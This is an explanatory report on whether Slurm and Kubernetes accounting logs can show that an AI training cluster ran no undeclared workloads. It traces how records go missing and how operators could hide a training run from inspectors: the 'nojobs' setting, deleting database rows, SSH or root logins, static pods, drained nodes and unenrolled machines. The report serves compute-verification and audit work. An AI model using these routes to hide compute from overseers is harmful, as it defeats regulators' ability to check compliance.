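# Cluster scheduler and job accounting logs as evidence of all workloads run

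## What a job log is and what it would have to prove

A job scheduler is the software that decides which programs run on a shared computing cluster, on which machines, and when. Schedulers usually work with an accounting system, which records who ran each job, where it ran, and when it started and ended. Computing centres use these records to bill people and plan purchases. In recent years, researchers who study how to verify compliance with rules on artificial intelligence have wanted evidence that a cluster for training AI models ran only what its operator declares. Job logs are an obvious place to look because they already list what ran, but it is less clear whether they can show that nothing else did.

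Accounting records have exposed an undeclared user before. In August 1986 a computer at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, an unclassified research institute in California, reported an accounting error. Clifford Stoll's *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (1988) explains that somebody had created an account with no matching billing address, so the laboratory's home-made accounting program could not balance its books. Stoll put the gap at 75 cents in his interview in C-SPAN's *The Cuckoo's Egg* (1989). Staff removed the account, but soon noticed someone with a system manager's powers trying to modify the accounting records. They attached printers and recorders to the incoming lines, and within days had the intruder's keystrokes on paper. Over the next ten months they watched him attack about 450 computers, most of them at military and defence-contractor sites, and enter more than 30. The Los Angeles Times'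 *U.S. Astronomer Snared Spy Ring* reported that West Germany announced three arrests in March 1989 over the alleged sale of military passwords to the Soviet Union.

The usage records showed that an account had used a little computer time, which was not suspicious in itself. The problem appeared only when someone compared them with the billing list, which had no matching entry. The intruder understood that accounting could expose him and disabled it wherever he could, including at a university in Bremen. He could not disable the printers, which were separate from the computer and, as Stoll points out, invisible even to an intruder with full privileges. He also could not tamper with the telephone records of a defence contractor in Virginia whose modems he had used. Those records showed that the attacks had begun many months before anyone at Berkeley noticed.

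The Berkeley case differs in one respect from a government asking an AI company what its cluster has been running. The people who ran Berkeley's machines were honest and the cheat came from outside, but the AI company's system manager might be the one cheating.

### What a scheduler records

A cluster is a set of servers, called nodes, networked so that many of them can work on one problem. In an AI cluster, a node usually holds several accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. A large training run can occupy hundreds or thousands of accelerators for weeks or months, and demand for them normally exceeds supply.

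Slurm is a widely used open-source scheduler developed by SchedMD. According to SchedMD's *Quick Start User Guide*, Slurm grants users access to nodes for a period, starts and monitors their work there, and manages the queue of waiting requests. A central program on a management node makes the scheduling decisions, and a smaller program on every compute node carries them out.

A user sends in a request for, say, two nodes for an hour to run a certain script. Once the scheduler accepts the request and gives it machines, it is a job, and the assignment of machines is the job's allocation. Inside the allocation the user can start one program or several, one after another or side by side. The guide prints a specimen listing from a small cluster, which also includes a request still in the queue:

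| Job number | Name | User | State | Time running | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65646 | chem | mike | running | 24 min 19 s | adev7, adev8 |
| 65647 | bio | joan | running | 9 s | adev14 |
| 65648 | math | phil | waiting | none | six, not yet available |

A companion listing shows that, of the ten nodes serving this queue, three are in use, four are idle and three are down. The two listings agree, since mike and joan hold three nodes between them, and phil's request for six has to wait because only four are free. But both listings come from the same scheduler, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than the disagreement at Berkeley was.

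The list of running jobs changes by the minute, but the accounting record lasts. SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* lists its basic contents as the job name, user name, allocated nodes, start and completion times, and exit status, a code that shows whether the program finished normally. Sites can choose to collect more, including the resources that individual tasks consumed. Allocations are customarily measured by multiplying accelerators by hours, so a job that holds 128 nodes of eight GPUs each for ten days has an allocation of 245,760 GPU-hours. That figure counts all GPUs assigned to the job, whether or not they were busy.

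### Why anyone wants proof of a negative

Some AI rules, in force or proposed, apply once the computing used to train a model passes a set total. That total is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. Regulators like this measure because training compute has been a fair indicator of what a model can do. But anyone reporting the total can lower it by leaving out some of the computing.

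Suppose the rule's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and a developer trains one model in three stages of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The total is 1.4 × 10^26, so the rule applies. If the developer hands over records of only the first two stages, they add up to 0.9 × 10^26, which is below the threshold. Every number in the declaration is true, so an inspector could check each one against the code, the data and the resulting model and find no fault.

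It is hard to look for the missing stage directly, because a permitted training run and a forbidden one need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data (Shavit 2023, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*). At the chip level, large training runs and other AI work all consist of the same basic arithmetic, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The proposals are therefore indirect. Shavit would show that a forbidden run did not happen partly by proving which other runs did. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an approach called compute accounting, in which a developer verifies all the workloads in its data centres, shows that none contributed to a run above the threshold, and shows that together they use up the centres' total capacity. A workload here is a piece of computing with one purpose,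 such as a training run, and may not correspond to a single job.

In this literature, the Prover operates the machines and makes the claim, and the Verifier checks it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, take the terms from computer security. Their Prover may be a company or a government, and their Verifier a government body or a third party. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes the Prover's task as proving that no undeclared workloads ran on a given cluster, a description that fits a job log well.

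The difficulty depends on the kind of Prover. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", which may gain from breaking the rule but will try only if it can still appear compliant. Such a Prover would naturally leave a job out of the log rather than falsify its entry. An inspector could catch a false entry because it contradicts other evidence, for example if the model it names doesn't exist, but an omitted job leaves no entry to check.

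### Accuracy and completeness

Financial auditors treat "what the books contain is true" and "the books contain everything" as separate claims and test them in opposite directions. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, gives the example of sales. An auditor checks that recorded sales really occurred by picking entries in the ledger and tracing them back to invoices and dispatch notes. The auditor must start with customer orders and follow them forward into the ledger to check that no sale is missing.

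An inspector who picks a hundred job records and finds the real training run behind each has tested the log's accuracy. Even checking every record this way would not reveal a run with no record. To test completeness, the inspector has to start with a trace the computing left elsewhere, such as an electricity reading or a saved copy of a model, and then look for the job that explains it.

*AS 1105* is an auditing standard from the PCAOB, the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies. It requires auditors who rely on information produced by the company to test either its accuracy and completeness or the company's controls over both. It ranks evidence from a knowledgeable independent source above evidence from inside the company. Under the standard, more evidence of one type cannot make up for poor quality. A job log is company-produced information in this sense, and having more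 rows does not make it more independent.

In what follows, completeness means that every workload run on a known set of machines appears in the records. Baker and colleagues separate undeclared uses of clusters that the Verifier knows about from clusters it has never heard of. Job records can help only with the former, because a log covers only machines whose scheduler writes to it. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses "completeness" differently, to mean that every GPU able to train a model is on the list of machines, and uses "correctness" for whether known chips do what their owner declared. Finding machines that are missing from the list takes other methods. Parshall looks for them by monitoring power on the electricity grid, where a hidden group of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, with cooling, would draw about 26 kilowatts, about as much as twenty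 American households.

Nuclear inspection gives some idea of how often inspectors can confirm that a declaration is accurate but not that it is complete. In 2024 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was inspecting 137 states that had accepted an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. NEI Magazine's *safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency concluded for 75 of them that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 61 it concluded this only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared. The analogy is loose, since undeclared nuclear activity includes whole hidden sites, but the question remained open even though these states had agreed to the wider access.

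### The argument in five premises

For a job log to show that a known cluster ran nothing undeclared, five things have to be true:

1. Coverage: all work on the accelerators passes through the scheduler.
2. Capture: every job leaves a record.
3. Integrity: the records stay unaltered.
4. Description: a record identifies the work that the job did.
5. Measure: the amounts in the records match the computation done.

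If all five conditions hold, the log accounts for all workloads. Coverage, capture and integrity keep entries from going missing. Description and measure make each entry useful as evidence, and without them a workload can stay hidden even when the log lists every job.

Coverage can fail on a machine that looks broken. In SchedMD's example cluster, three of the ten nodes are down and marked as not responding. A server may not respond because it is dead or because the operator has stopped Slurm's program on it. In the second case, the server can keep computing, because Slurm requires no changes to the kernel (the core of the operating system) and is, by SchedMD's description, relatively self-contained. If the operator trains a model on those three nodes without Slurm, the log will have no record of it, even though it is accurate for the other seven.

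Whether a job is logged depends on how the scheduler is configured. With Slurm's "nojobs" option, jobs run as usual but the accounting system stores no information about them. SchedMD suggests it for sites that want to enforce usage limits and do not much care about utilization. An operator could turn it on for a week, and the log would omit everything that ran in that week. The intruder in Bremen did much the same when he disabled accounting. This is a crude way to hide jobs, because an empty week on a busy cluster would look suspicious.

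Slurm's accounting service keeps its records in MySQL or MariaDB, which are general-purpose databases, so whoever administers the database can delete the record of a single job. This breaks the log's integrity, and the remaining records make it look as if a few nodes stood idle for some hours, which happens on every cluster.

A log's description of a job can be wrong even when the other details are right. In the table above, joan's job is named "bio", but users choose their own job names. If the job actually trains a language model, the log has the right user, node and times, but the Verifier still has an undeclared workload.

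SchedMD's guide also contains a good example for measure. A user reserves 1,024 nodes and runs a small program on them that prints pi to five decimal places. If the user then forgot to close the session, the allocation would come to as many node-hours as a serious training run of the same length. Conversely, an operator could run 1,024 nodes at full load, declare only the operations that a half-idle job would have performed, and cite an allocation record that is consistent with either workload.

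A Prover who wants to hide something needs only one of these openings. Baker and colleagues make the same point about their own scheme, which also depends on several claims holding at once. They argue that a rational cheat would target the check least likely to catch it, so the weakest check roughly determines the strength of the whole scheme. They add that a cheat might instead spread small violations over several checks. Ordinary sloppiness also adds up, even if nobody cheats. Suppose that 98 percent of accelerator time passes through the scheduler, that 98 percent of that leaves a record, and that 98 percent of those records survive intact. The log then covers about 94 percent of the accelerator time. On a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, the missing part is equivalent to nearly 590 GPUs running nonstop.

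## How a job record is made and how records go missing

Slurm uses one set of programs to run jobs and another to store their records, so a job can finish normally while its record gets lost on the way to the database. This happens even on clusters whose operators aren't trying to hide anything. Two well-documented cases come from Los Alamos and Sandia, American nuclear-weapons laboratories that need the records for their own reporting.

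### From submission to database

Suppose a user called ana wants to train a model on 16 nodes with eight GPUs each. She writes a script and submits it with `sbatch`, which sends her request to Slurm's central controller, slurmctld. The controller gives the job a number and, once 16 nodes are free, allocates them to her. Slurm's program on the compute nodes, slurmd, then starts the script.

Slurm divides each job into steps. The script runs as the "batch" step, and each program it launches through Slurm becomes a numbered step, starting from 0. Some jobs also have an "extern" step, which can hold processes from a direct login to the node. Every step has its own entry under the job's main entry.

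Slurm can run jobs without a database. Its controller keeps current jobs in memory and, by default, clears each one five minutes after it finishes, according to SchedMD's manual page for *slurm.conf*, Slurm's main configuration file. To create a lasting record, the controller has to send messages to another program, slurmdbd, which writes them to an SQL database. The controller sends one message when a job starts and another when it ends, and does the same for each step of the job.

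Some months later, ana's record might look like the table below. The values are fictional, but the fields are real and are defined in ManKier's copy of the manual page for *sacct*, the command that prints Slurm's records.

| Field | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Job name | run7 | typed by the user |
| Submitted command | sbatch -N16 --gres=gpu:8 run7.sh | typed by the user |
| Time limit | 2 days | typed by the user |
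| User | ana | her login |
| Job number | 70412 | assigned by the scheduler |
| Nodes | gpu[001-016] | assigned by the scheduler |
| Allocated resources | 16 nodes, 1,536 CPUs, 128 GPUs | assigned by the scheduler |
| Start | 2 March 2026, 08:15:20 | scheduler's clock |
| End | 3 March 2026, 20:15:20 | scheduler's clock |
| CPU time | 55,296 hours | calculated: CPUs × elapsed time |
| Total CPU | 6,912 hours | measured on the nodes |
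| Peak memory of one task | 610 GB | measured on the nodes |
| Exit code | 0 | returned by the user's script |

Ana's allocation was 128 GPUs for 36 hours, or 4,608 GPU-hours. Two CPU fields are easy to confuse: "CPU time" would be 55,296 hours even if every processor were idle, while "total CPU" is the time processors spent working for the job. Slurm records the measured values for each step, so a listing of jobs without their steps shows zeros for them. Sites can also turn the measurements off, and Slurm collects no energy readings unless the administrator sets them up. The nodes and times are the most dependable part of the record because they come from the scheduler and every job has them.

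### The GPU count is optional

By default, Slurm tracks processors, memory, nodes and a few other resources, but not GPUs. Ana's record has a GPU count only because an administrator configured Slurm to track them.

*sacct cannot print GPU usage information* (Nielsen, 2021) describes a case of missing GPU records at the physics department of the Technical University of Denmark. Management wanted a report on what each job had used. Nielsen could see the GPUs of running jobs, but the database had no GPU counts for finished ones. A SchedMD engineer pointed him to the setting that adds GPUs to the tracked resources. New records then included GPU counts, but the counts for earlier jobs were lost.

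A missing GPU count matters less for large training runs, because they normally take whole nodes. If a record lists 16 nodes and the inspector knows that each has eight GPUs, the inspector can work out that the job was allocated 128 GPUs. The same method works for the optional job log in AWS's managed Slurm service, which has no GPU field but records each machine's type. The method fails when several jobs share a node.

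On a cluster with two kinds of GPU, Slurm can also record the wrong kind. If the site tracks GPUs only by model and a job requests GPUs without naming a model, Slurm may record the job under either one. Chips of different generations can differ severalfold in speed, so this error would carry over into any FLOP estimate.

### Jobs that leave no record

If an administrator installs Slurm without setting a storage type for accounting, the cluster works but keeps no accounting records. The "nojobs" option also stops all job records, but it is harder to set by accident because the setting "all" doesn't include it and the administrator has to name it. The "nosteps" option keeps each job's main entry but drops the steps along with the measured values.

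Records can also disappear even when all these settings are right. If slurmdbd stops responding, the controller queues its messages until the connection returns. The queue's default size is twice the number of jobs the controller may hold plus four times the number of nodes, with a minimum of 10,000 messages. Under the default limit of 10,000 jobs, a cluster of 1,000 nodes can queue 24,000 messages.

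When the queue fills, the controller by default discards the waiting messages about steps. If the queue fills again, the controller also discards the messages about job starts. Messages about job ends and node states then fill the freed space, and once it runs out the controller keeps no new messages. A log line in *sacct issue* (Dennis, 2019), a post to a users' forum, shows the first stage, with the queue full at 20,140 messages and the controller discarding a step-start message. The default formula gives that limit for a cluster of 35 nodes.

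A job with a single numbered step needs at least four messages, so a queue with 24,000 places can hold at most 6,000 such jobs. One of Sandia's larger clusters finishes 20 to 60 jobs a day, and at that pace such jobs would take over three months to fill the queue. But a single job can start up to 40,000 steps by default, so a script that started that many during an outage could overflow the queue by itself. A training cluster that runs a few big jobs is therefore more likely to lose records of steps this way than records of whole jobs.

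Slurm's controller still discards job records by default when its queue is full, although Los Alamos asked SchedMD to change this. Senator's *Tunable to set behavior when dbd.msgs is at capacity* (2018) reports that a summer project at the laboratory on Slurm's failures found discarded records, first on a test cluster and soon afterwards in production, where jobs showed wrong or unknown end times. Senator argued that losing records was sometimes worse than not running jobs. In 2020, SchedMD released an optional "exit" setting that shuts the controller down when the queue is full.

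A full queue leaves warnings in the controller's log, but the failure at Sandia left none. Nicole (2024), in *Jobs not writing to the database*, reported that two of six clusters sharing a database had stopped writing to it, and that Sandia had lost three days of job information in one weekend failure. The problem recurred in March 2025. The cluster kept running jobs, and its message queue read zero throughout, as if every message had arrived. After two days the database had missed more than 600 jobs. Nicole restarted the system to stop the loss, and the support ticket records no cause.

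The Sandia team noticed the problem because it compared the controller's list of running jobs with the database and counted finished jobs each day. It had also kept a plain text log of completed jobs, which SchedMD describes as "probably redundant" on a cluster with database accounting, but the log contained jobs that the database lacked. According to Nicole, the problem came back about once a quarter. A gap of two and a half days per quarter is between 2 and 3 percent of the time, close to the capture loss assumed in the earlier example.

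Software faults have also caused losses. SchedMD's *Jobs that have completed show up as runaway jobs* (2018) describes a bug in two Slurm releases that could destroy accounting records if slurmdbd went down. Repairs can lose records too. In SchedMD's *slurmdbd* (2017), an engineer told a site with a blocked queue that it could move the queue file aside, which would lose everything in the file but let new records through.

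### Runaway jobs

Sometimes the database receives the message that a job has started but not the message that it has ended, so it goes on listing the job as running. The *runaway job functions* in Slurm's source code define a runaway job as one that the controller no longer has but that the database lists with a start time and no end time.

In December 2019, Caltech had 235 runaway jobs, spread over about twenty users (Bartelt, 2019, *Hundreds of "runaway" jobs*). SchedMD's engineer listed lost connections, database timeouts, crashes and bugs as possible causes. The cause stayed unknown because the newest runaway jobs dated from 3 December and Caltech's surviving logs began on 9 December.

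Slurm's repair command closes job records left without an end time by setting the end time to the latest of the start, eligibility and submission times. For a job that ran, that is normally the start time, so its recorded usage becomes zero. Suppose the message reporting the end of ana's job was lost. Thirty days after the job started, the database would show 92,160 GPU-hours of usage. After the repair it would show zero, and the true figure of 4,608 would not be recorded.

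Large errors of this kind can show up in usage totals. Jacobsen's *sacctmgr show runawayjobs not finding runawayjobs* (2017) investigates why Edison, a supercomputer at Lawrence Berkeley, had apparently delivered twice the maximum possible hours in a day. Part of the answer was an unclosed record for a job on 5,000 nodes, which Slurm's command for finding runaway jobs had missed. An engineer's reply in Day's *runaway jobs in slurmdb* (2018) explains that the command at the time examined only jobs marked as pending, running or suspended, although some runaway jobs had other labels. An unclosed record for a job on five nodes would hardly have changed Edison's total, so Jacobsen might never have looked for it.

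### Deletion by age

Slurm keeps database records indefinitely unless the administrator sets an age limit. It then deletes records older than the limit, and archives them first only if the administrator has also turned on archiving, which is off by default. The sample configuration in SchedMD's *slurmdbd.conf* archives and removes job records after twelve months, but deletes step records after one month without archiving them. On such a cluster, an inspector who arrived in June would find the main entry for ana's March job but none of the measurements from its step records.

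Retention practices vary. *SlurmDB Archive settings* (Edmon, 2022), a Harvard administrator's message to other Slurm users, gives a six-month limit for all records, with archiving turned on for both jobs and steps. Archives can also be lost if they are left in the default location, /tmp, a directory for temporary files that many systems clear automatically. Usage summaries, which the sample configuration keeps for 24 months, can outlast the records of the jobs they cover. An inspector could then learn how much an account had used, but not which jobs had used it.

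A job record can exist but not appear in a printout. With no options, `sacct` lists only jobs since midnight, and it shows ordinary users only their own jobs. An inspector who receives a printout should ask which command produced it.

An inspector can easily check for all these losses by looking for gaps in the job numbers. The controller raises the number by one for each new job, whether or not the database stores anything. AWS's sample log, for example, contains every number from 1 to 13. If ana's job 70412 were followed in the database by job 70950, the inspector would know to ask about the 537 numbers in between, even if somebody had used "nojobs" that week. The gap would not show what those jobs did, and an administrator can reset the counter, but an honest operator should be able to explain the gap.

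### Kubernetes

Many AI clusters use Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software in containers, which are packages that hold a program and the files it needs. Kubernetes was developed mainly around services such as websites, where operators care mostly about what is running now. It has no built-in equivalent of Slurm's accounting database.

The central program in Kubernetes is the API server. To use GPUs, a user sends it a description of a pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes schedules. The description lists one or more containers and the resources they need. The API server saves this description as an object in a database called etcd. The scheduler chooses a node, and a program on that node, the kubelet, starts the containers and reports their status. While the object exists, it is a fairly good record, with the container image, the node, the times and normally the number of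 GPUs.

Deleting a pod removes its object from etcd, which holds the cluster's current state rather than a history, so the API server then returns nothing for it. Deletion is routine. Users delete pods they have finished with, operators can set Kubernetes to remove completed work after a delay, and by default the system automatically starts clearing out finished pods once more than 12,500 have accumulated. Kubernetes also produces short notices called events, such as one reporting that the scheduler has placed a pod on a node, but by default it keeps them for only an hour.

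The closest thing Kubernetes has to an accounting log is the audit log, where the API server records the requests it receives. The server logs nothing until the operator supplies a policy specifying which requests to log and in how much detail. At the "Metadata" level, an entry shows that a user called ana created a pod called run7, and when, but leaves out the contents of her request, including the number of GPUs. The "Request" level includes the contents. If the policy applies that level to pod creation, node assignment and status updates, an inspector could piece together roughly what a Slurm record contains.

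Audit entries can get lost too. If the API server sends them to a collector in batches, it drops entries when its buffer overflows. In a stricter mode, it rejects any request whose arrival it cannot log. Los Alamos wanted a similar option in Slurm.

| | Slurm | Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting history | database, if the operator sets it up | audit log, if the operator supplies a policy |
| After the work ends | database entry stays until any age limit | pod object stays until deletion |
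| GPU count | stored only if the operator adds GPUs to the tracked resources | normally in the pod object; in the audit log only with request contents |
| When logging fails | controller discards messages or, if set to, exits | API server drops entries or, if set to, refuses requests |
| Sign of a missing record | skipped job number | none in pod names, which need not run in sequence |

### What an honest operator has to set up

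On a cluster with default settings, a missing record is weak evidence of anything, because there are so many innocent explanations. An operator who wants the absence of a record to count has to remove most of them before the period in question begins. With Slurm, that means at least the following:

- Turn on database accounting without "nojobs" or "nosteps", and add GPUs to the tracked resources. Nielsen's experience shows that this can't be done afterwards.
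- Choose "exit" over "discard" for a full message queue, and accept that a long database failure will stop new jobs.
- Write completed jobs to a second log that doesn't pass through slurmdbd.
- Archive records before deleting them, in a permanent directory, and keep the programs' own logs for as long as an inspector might need them.
- List every runaway job before repairing it, together with its true end time if another log has it.

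The operator of a Kubernetes cluster needs an audit policy that records the contents of pod requests. The operator also needs to use the strict logging mode and keep the logs in storage that outlasts both the pods and the server's own log files.

These settings would not have prevented the loss at Sandia, because the "exit" option acts only on a full queue and the queue there was empty. The operator also has to frequently compare the jobs that are running with the jobs in the database. Sandia's daily count looked normal on the day the writing stopped because it included jobs that had finished that morning, and it did not fall to zero until the next day.

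## Work that starts without the scheduler

A skipped job number can reveal a lost record, but only for work that was assigned a number. If somebody logs in to a node and starts a program there by hand, Slurm receives no request and assigns no number, so the sequence has no gap. Such a program violates the coverage premise that all work on the accelerators passes through the scheduler.

Slurm alone can't rule out work that starts without it, because it handles only the requests people send it. The operating system on each node, usually Linux, controls whether a program may run. Linux checks whether the person starting the program has permission to use the files and devices it needs, but doesn't require the program to belong to a job.

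Whether Slurm can account for a program depends on what started it. When Slurm starts ana's script, one of Slurm's own programs is the script's parent, and Slurm can measure and limit everything the script starts. If ana logs in to the node over SSH, the standard tool for remote login, the SSH server is the parent of whatever she starts. Cox (2015), in a conference talk from Brigham Young University's supercomputing lab, explained that the SSH server has no connection to Slurm. Slurm doesn't account for or limit programs started from it, and it doesn't stop them when the job ends.

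An ordinary user can start work without the scheduler only if the administrators leave the nodes open to direct logins. Administrators can log in at any time, and the cluster's owner can tell them what to run.

### Ordinary users

Users often have innocent reasons to start programs over SSH. Some multi-node software uses it to launch its own parts. Suppose ana's script runs on the first of her 16 nodes and starts the rest of the work on the other 15 over SSH. Slurm still records 16 nodes and 4,608 GPU-hours, because those figures come from the allocation. But it measures processor time on only one node, so her recorded total would be about 432 hours instead of 6,912, and an inspector might conclude that 15 nodes were idle. Cox advised against launching programs this way, but accepted that users would keep doing it.

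A login leaves a bigger gap in the log when the user has no job on the node, because the log then has no entry at all. Slurm's source code includes an optional module, pam_slurm_adopt, that Linux can run to check logins before admitting users, whether or not they have a job on the node. According to SchedMD's *pam_slurm_adopt*, the module refuses the login if the user has no job there. If the user has one, the module attaches the session to that job's "extern" step, so that Slurm counts the session's usage and ends the session when the job ends.

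When a user has several jobs on the node, the module has to work out which one the login belongs to. It contacts Slurm on the machine the login came from, and Slurm looks up which job opened the connection. This usually fails when the user has come from a login node, where people prepare work before submitting it. By default, the module then picks the user's newest job on the node. The usage may therefore be recorded under the wrong job number, though still under the right user and machine.

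Sites have to set up pam_slurm_adopt themselves. CoreWeave, which rents out GPU clusters, offers a version of Slurm called SUNK. According to its documentation, last modified on 2 December 2026, compute nodes accept SSH logins by default in SUNK 8.0 and later, and CoreWeave does not configure the module for its customers. Until a customer configures it, any user with an SSH key for the cluster can log in to any compute node and start work that "escapes resource accounting". CoreWeave tells customers to configure the module wherever users have such keys.

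An honest customer can easily get this wrong. SUNK's compute nodes lose their login settings at every restart, so the customer must supply a script that adds the rule back each time. The module also needs a particular Slurm setting. Later 7.x releases added it by default, customers had to add it themselves in 8.0, and 8.1 normally adds it again. If the module's file is missing, the login goes ahead without the check. SchedMD suggests the same arrangement for sites that keep Slurm on shared storage, because otherwise a storage failure could lock everyone out. An inspector who finds the rule in a configuration file should therefore also try to log in to a node without a job.

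Even that test can miss a fault. Ratnasamy (2026, *pam_slurm_adopt*) described a site that blocked logins from users without a job but failed to contain the sessions it let in. Ratnasamy requested 2 GB of memory, logged in to the same node from a second window, and created a 4 GB variable without an error. The second session also stayed open after the job ended. Other operators suspected a conflicting login module, or another check that had admitted the user first. At a site with this fault, a user could start work during a short job and continue it after the job's record had closed.

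Some login methods can also interfere with the module. *slurm_pam_adopt module not working*, an exchange on a Slurm mailing list, recommends turning off one of SSH's login methods on compute nodes because the module fails under it. SchedMD warns that multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, may stop the module from attaching sessions to jobs. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), a draft guide from the US standards agency NIST, recommends multi-factor login for entering a cluster but allows connections between its nodes without it. A site can therefore require the second proof only at the login node and still follow the draft's rule that users may reach only the compute nodes the scheduler has assigned to them.

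Some operators also kill user programs left behind outside any job. Nikhef, a Dutch physics institute, published a script that does this for two other schedulers, PBS and Torque, while exempting system accounts. Nikhef's *Prune User Processes on PBS, Torque Batch Nodes* explains that people leave such programs behind "inadvertently or deliberately to escape accounting".

On Kubernetes, users may be able to skip the queue without skipping the scheduler. A site that shares GPUs among teams can add a queueing system such as Kueue, which holds work until a quota has room for it. But Verda, a GPU cloud, tells its customers that workloads without the queue's label "bypass Kueue entirely". According to Red Hat's *Managing jobs and workloads*, Red Hat's version manages only the parts of a cluster that an administrator has labelled for it. Administrators can set Kueue to suspend unlabelled work until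 somebody adds a label, although the default exempts two areas reserved for system software, according to Kueue's *Setup manageJobsWithoutQueueName*. Work that skips Kueue still goes through the Kubernetes API server, so an inspector should ask for the API server's records as well as the queue's.

An ordinary user would struggle to hide a large training run in any of these ways. Slurm treats a node without a job as free and may soon give it to somebody else, whose program would then compete with the hidden run for GPUs and memory. If this happened on hundreds of nodes for weeks, other users would complain. An administrator can avoid this by taking the nodes out of service first.

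### Administrators

Root, the Linux administrator account, is exempt from the login rule. SchedMD explains that pam_slurm_adopt always admits root, even before it checks how Slurm is configured. A site can also exempt administrators' personal accounts. If an administrator has a job on the node, the order of the checks determines whether the module attaches the session to that job or is skipped. The exemption exists because a broken node often has no job on it, so a strict rule would keep out the person who came to repair it.

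Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024) warn in *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture*, another NIST guide, that root access on one compute node may be equivalent to root on every system in the cluster, depending on how the site has set it up. They also describe remote-management hardware that works independently of a node's processor and operating system. Administrators use it to restart unresponsive machines and install operating systems. A new operating system need not include Slurm, and without it the node would look as broken as the three nodes in SchedMD's example cluster.

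Some work routinely runs outside the scheduler. Every node runs background services, such as the SSH server, that start with the machine and belong to no job. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *LBNL Node Health Check (NHC)* describes a tool that Slurm can run on every node every five minutes to check, for example, the number of processor cores and the amount of memory. These checks leave no job record. The claim that all work passes through the scheduler is therefore false on any cluster if taken literally. A more useful claim is that nothing uses the accelerators outside a job, apart from a short list of known services. Sites can write their own health checks, so a site could add one that looks for programs that break this rule.

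Kubernetes can start work without its scheduler. The kubelet normally starts the pods that the scheduler has assigned to its node, but it can also start pods defined in a directory on its machine or at a web address. Kubernetes' *Static Pods* (2026) explains that these "static pods" are mainly used to run Kubernetes' own control programs. The API server and the scheduler often start this way because they can't place themselves on a node before they are running. An inspector therefore can't treat every static pod as a violation.

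Most static pods remain visible. For each one, the kubelet tries to create a "mirror pod" on the API server, whose name ends with the node's name. An administrator can see the mirror but can't control the static pod through it. If the mirror is deleted, the static pod keeps running and the kubelet creates a new mirror.

One exception is a static pod that fails admission control, the checks the API server applies before it accepts a pod. The kubelet doesn't register such a pod with the API server, but the pod still runs, according to a Kubernetes security guide last modified in January 2026. A static pod that breaks the cluster's rules can thus be less visible than one that follows them, and somebody has to look on the node itself to find it.

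The same guide describes other kinds of access that the audit log misses. Direct access to the kubelet lets somebody run commands in existing containers, and access to the container runtime, the program that starts containers on a node, lets them launch new ones. Somebody who can write directly to etcd, the cluster's database, can create new workloads. These requests don't pass through the API server, so the audit log wouldn't record them even if its policy were to record everything. Kubernetes advises operators to restrict all three kinds of access, and to audit and centrally report access to the places where static pod definitions are stored.

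### Owners

The owner of a cluster doesn't need to get around any of this software, and can simply decide which machines the scheduler controls.

The least conspicuous option is to withdraw nodes for maintenance. An administrator can "drain" a node so that Slurm gives it no new jobs. Slurm's accounting database keeps events for nodes that are drained or down, although SchedMD notes that it omits temporary states such as draining, when a node is still finishing its last jobs. *Node switching randomly to down state* (Tailleur, 2025) includes an event for node FX12, which went down on 8 September 2025 with the recorded reason "Not responding". It had been down for 15 days and eight and a half hours when Tailleur looked it up. A node with eight GPUs could provide nearly 2,950 GPU-hours of secret work in that time, and its event record would look the same.

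Suppose 3 percent of a cluster's 10,000 GPUs are recorded as out of service at any time, and each GPU could sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a plausible rate for an Nvidia H100 in training. If those 300 GPUs were secretly running, they could do about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, which is less than 4 percent of a 10^26 threshold. To hide the missing stage of 0.5 × 10^26 FLOP from the earlier example, the owner would need to record almost 4,000 GPUs as out of service all year. Faster chips would reduce that number, but an inspector who added up the downtime would probably still notice it, and could then compare the recorded reasons with repair tickets and orders for spare parts.

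A machine that the scheduler has never controlled doesn't even leave a downtime event. Slurm tracks only the nodes that an administrator has entered in its configuration, so the accounting database looks the same whether or not other machines exist. To find them, an inspector has to compare Slurm's list of nodes with delivery notes, a count of the racks, or the connections on the network switches. Some machines will be legitimately missing from Slurm's list, such as spares and new machines still under test.

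Companies that offer AI models to the public also need accelerators for inference, which means running a finished model to answer people's requests. They may keep these machines in a separate pool with its own scheduler. The training cluster's log could then be complete and accurate but omit a model trained on the inference pool at night, when fewer requests come in. A Verifier would also need the inference pool's records and a history of which machines moved between the pool and the training cluster. A single scheduler for everything would make this easier, and it can work on a very large scale. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* reports that the company runs hundreds of thousands of jobs from many different applications on its internal scheduler, Borg, across clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines.

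When a developer rents machines from a cloud provider, the developer decides what they run. A provider that rents out whole machines may see only which machines the customer had and for how long. A bill for 128 nodes of eight GPUs each for 30 days covers 737,280 GPU-hours. If the customer's job log adds up to 600,000, the other 137,280 are unaccounted for, and the bill doesn't show whether those GPUs were idle or busy. The bill does at least come from a company that the developer doesn't control.

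| Route | Who can use it | Trace outside the job log |
|---|---|---|
| Direct login to a node | users, if the site permits it | login records on the node |
| Kubernetes work that skips the queue | users, if the site permits it | pod object; audit log, if set up |
| Root login or background service | administrators | login records and service settings on the node |
| Static pod | administrators, or anyone who can change the node's pod definitions | usually a mirror pod; otherwise only traces on the node |
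| Node withdrawn for maintenance | administrators; owner | downtime event with a reason; repair records |
| Machine never enrolled | owner | purchase records; the machine itself |
| Separate inference pool | owner | the pool's own records |
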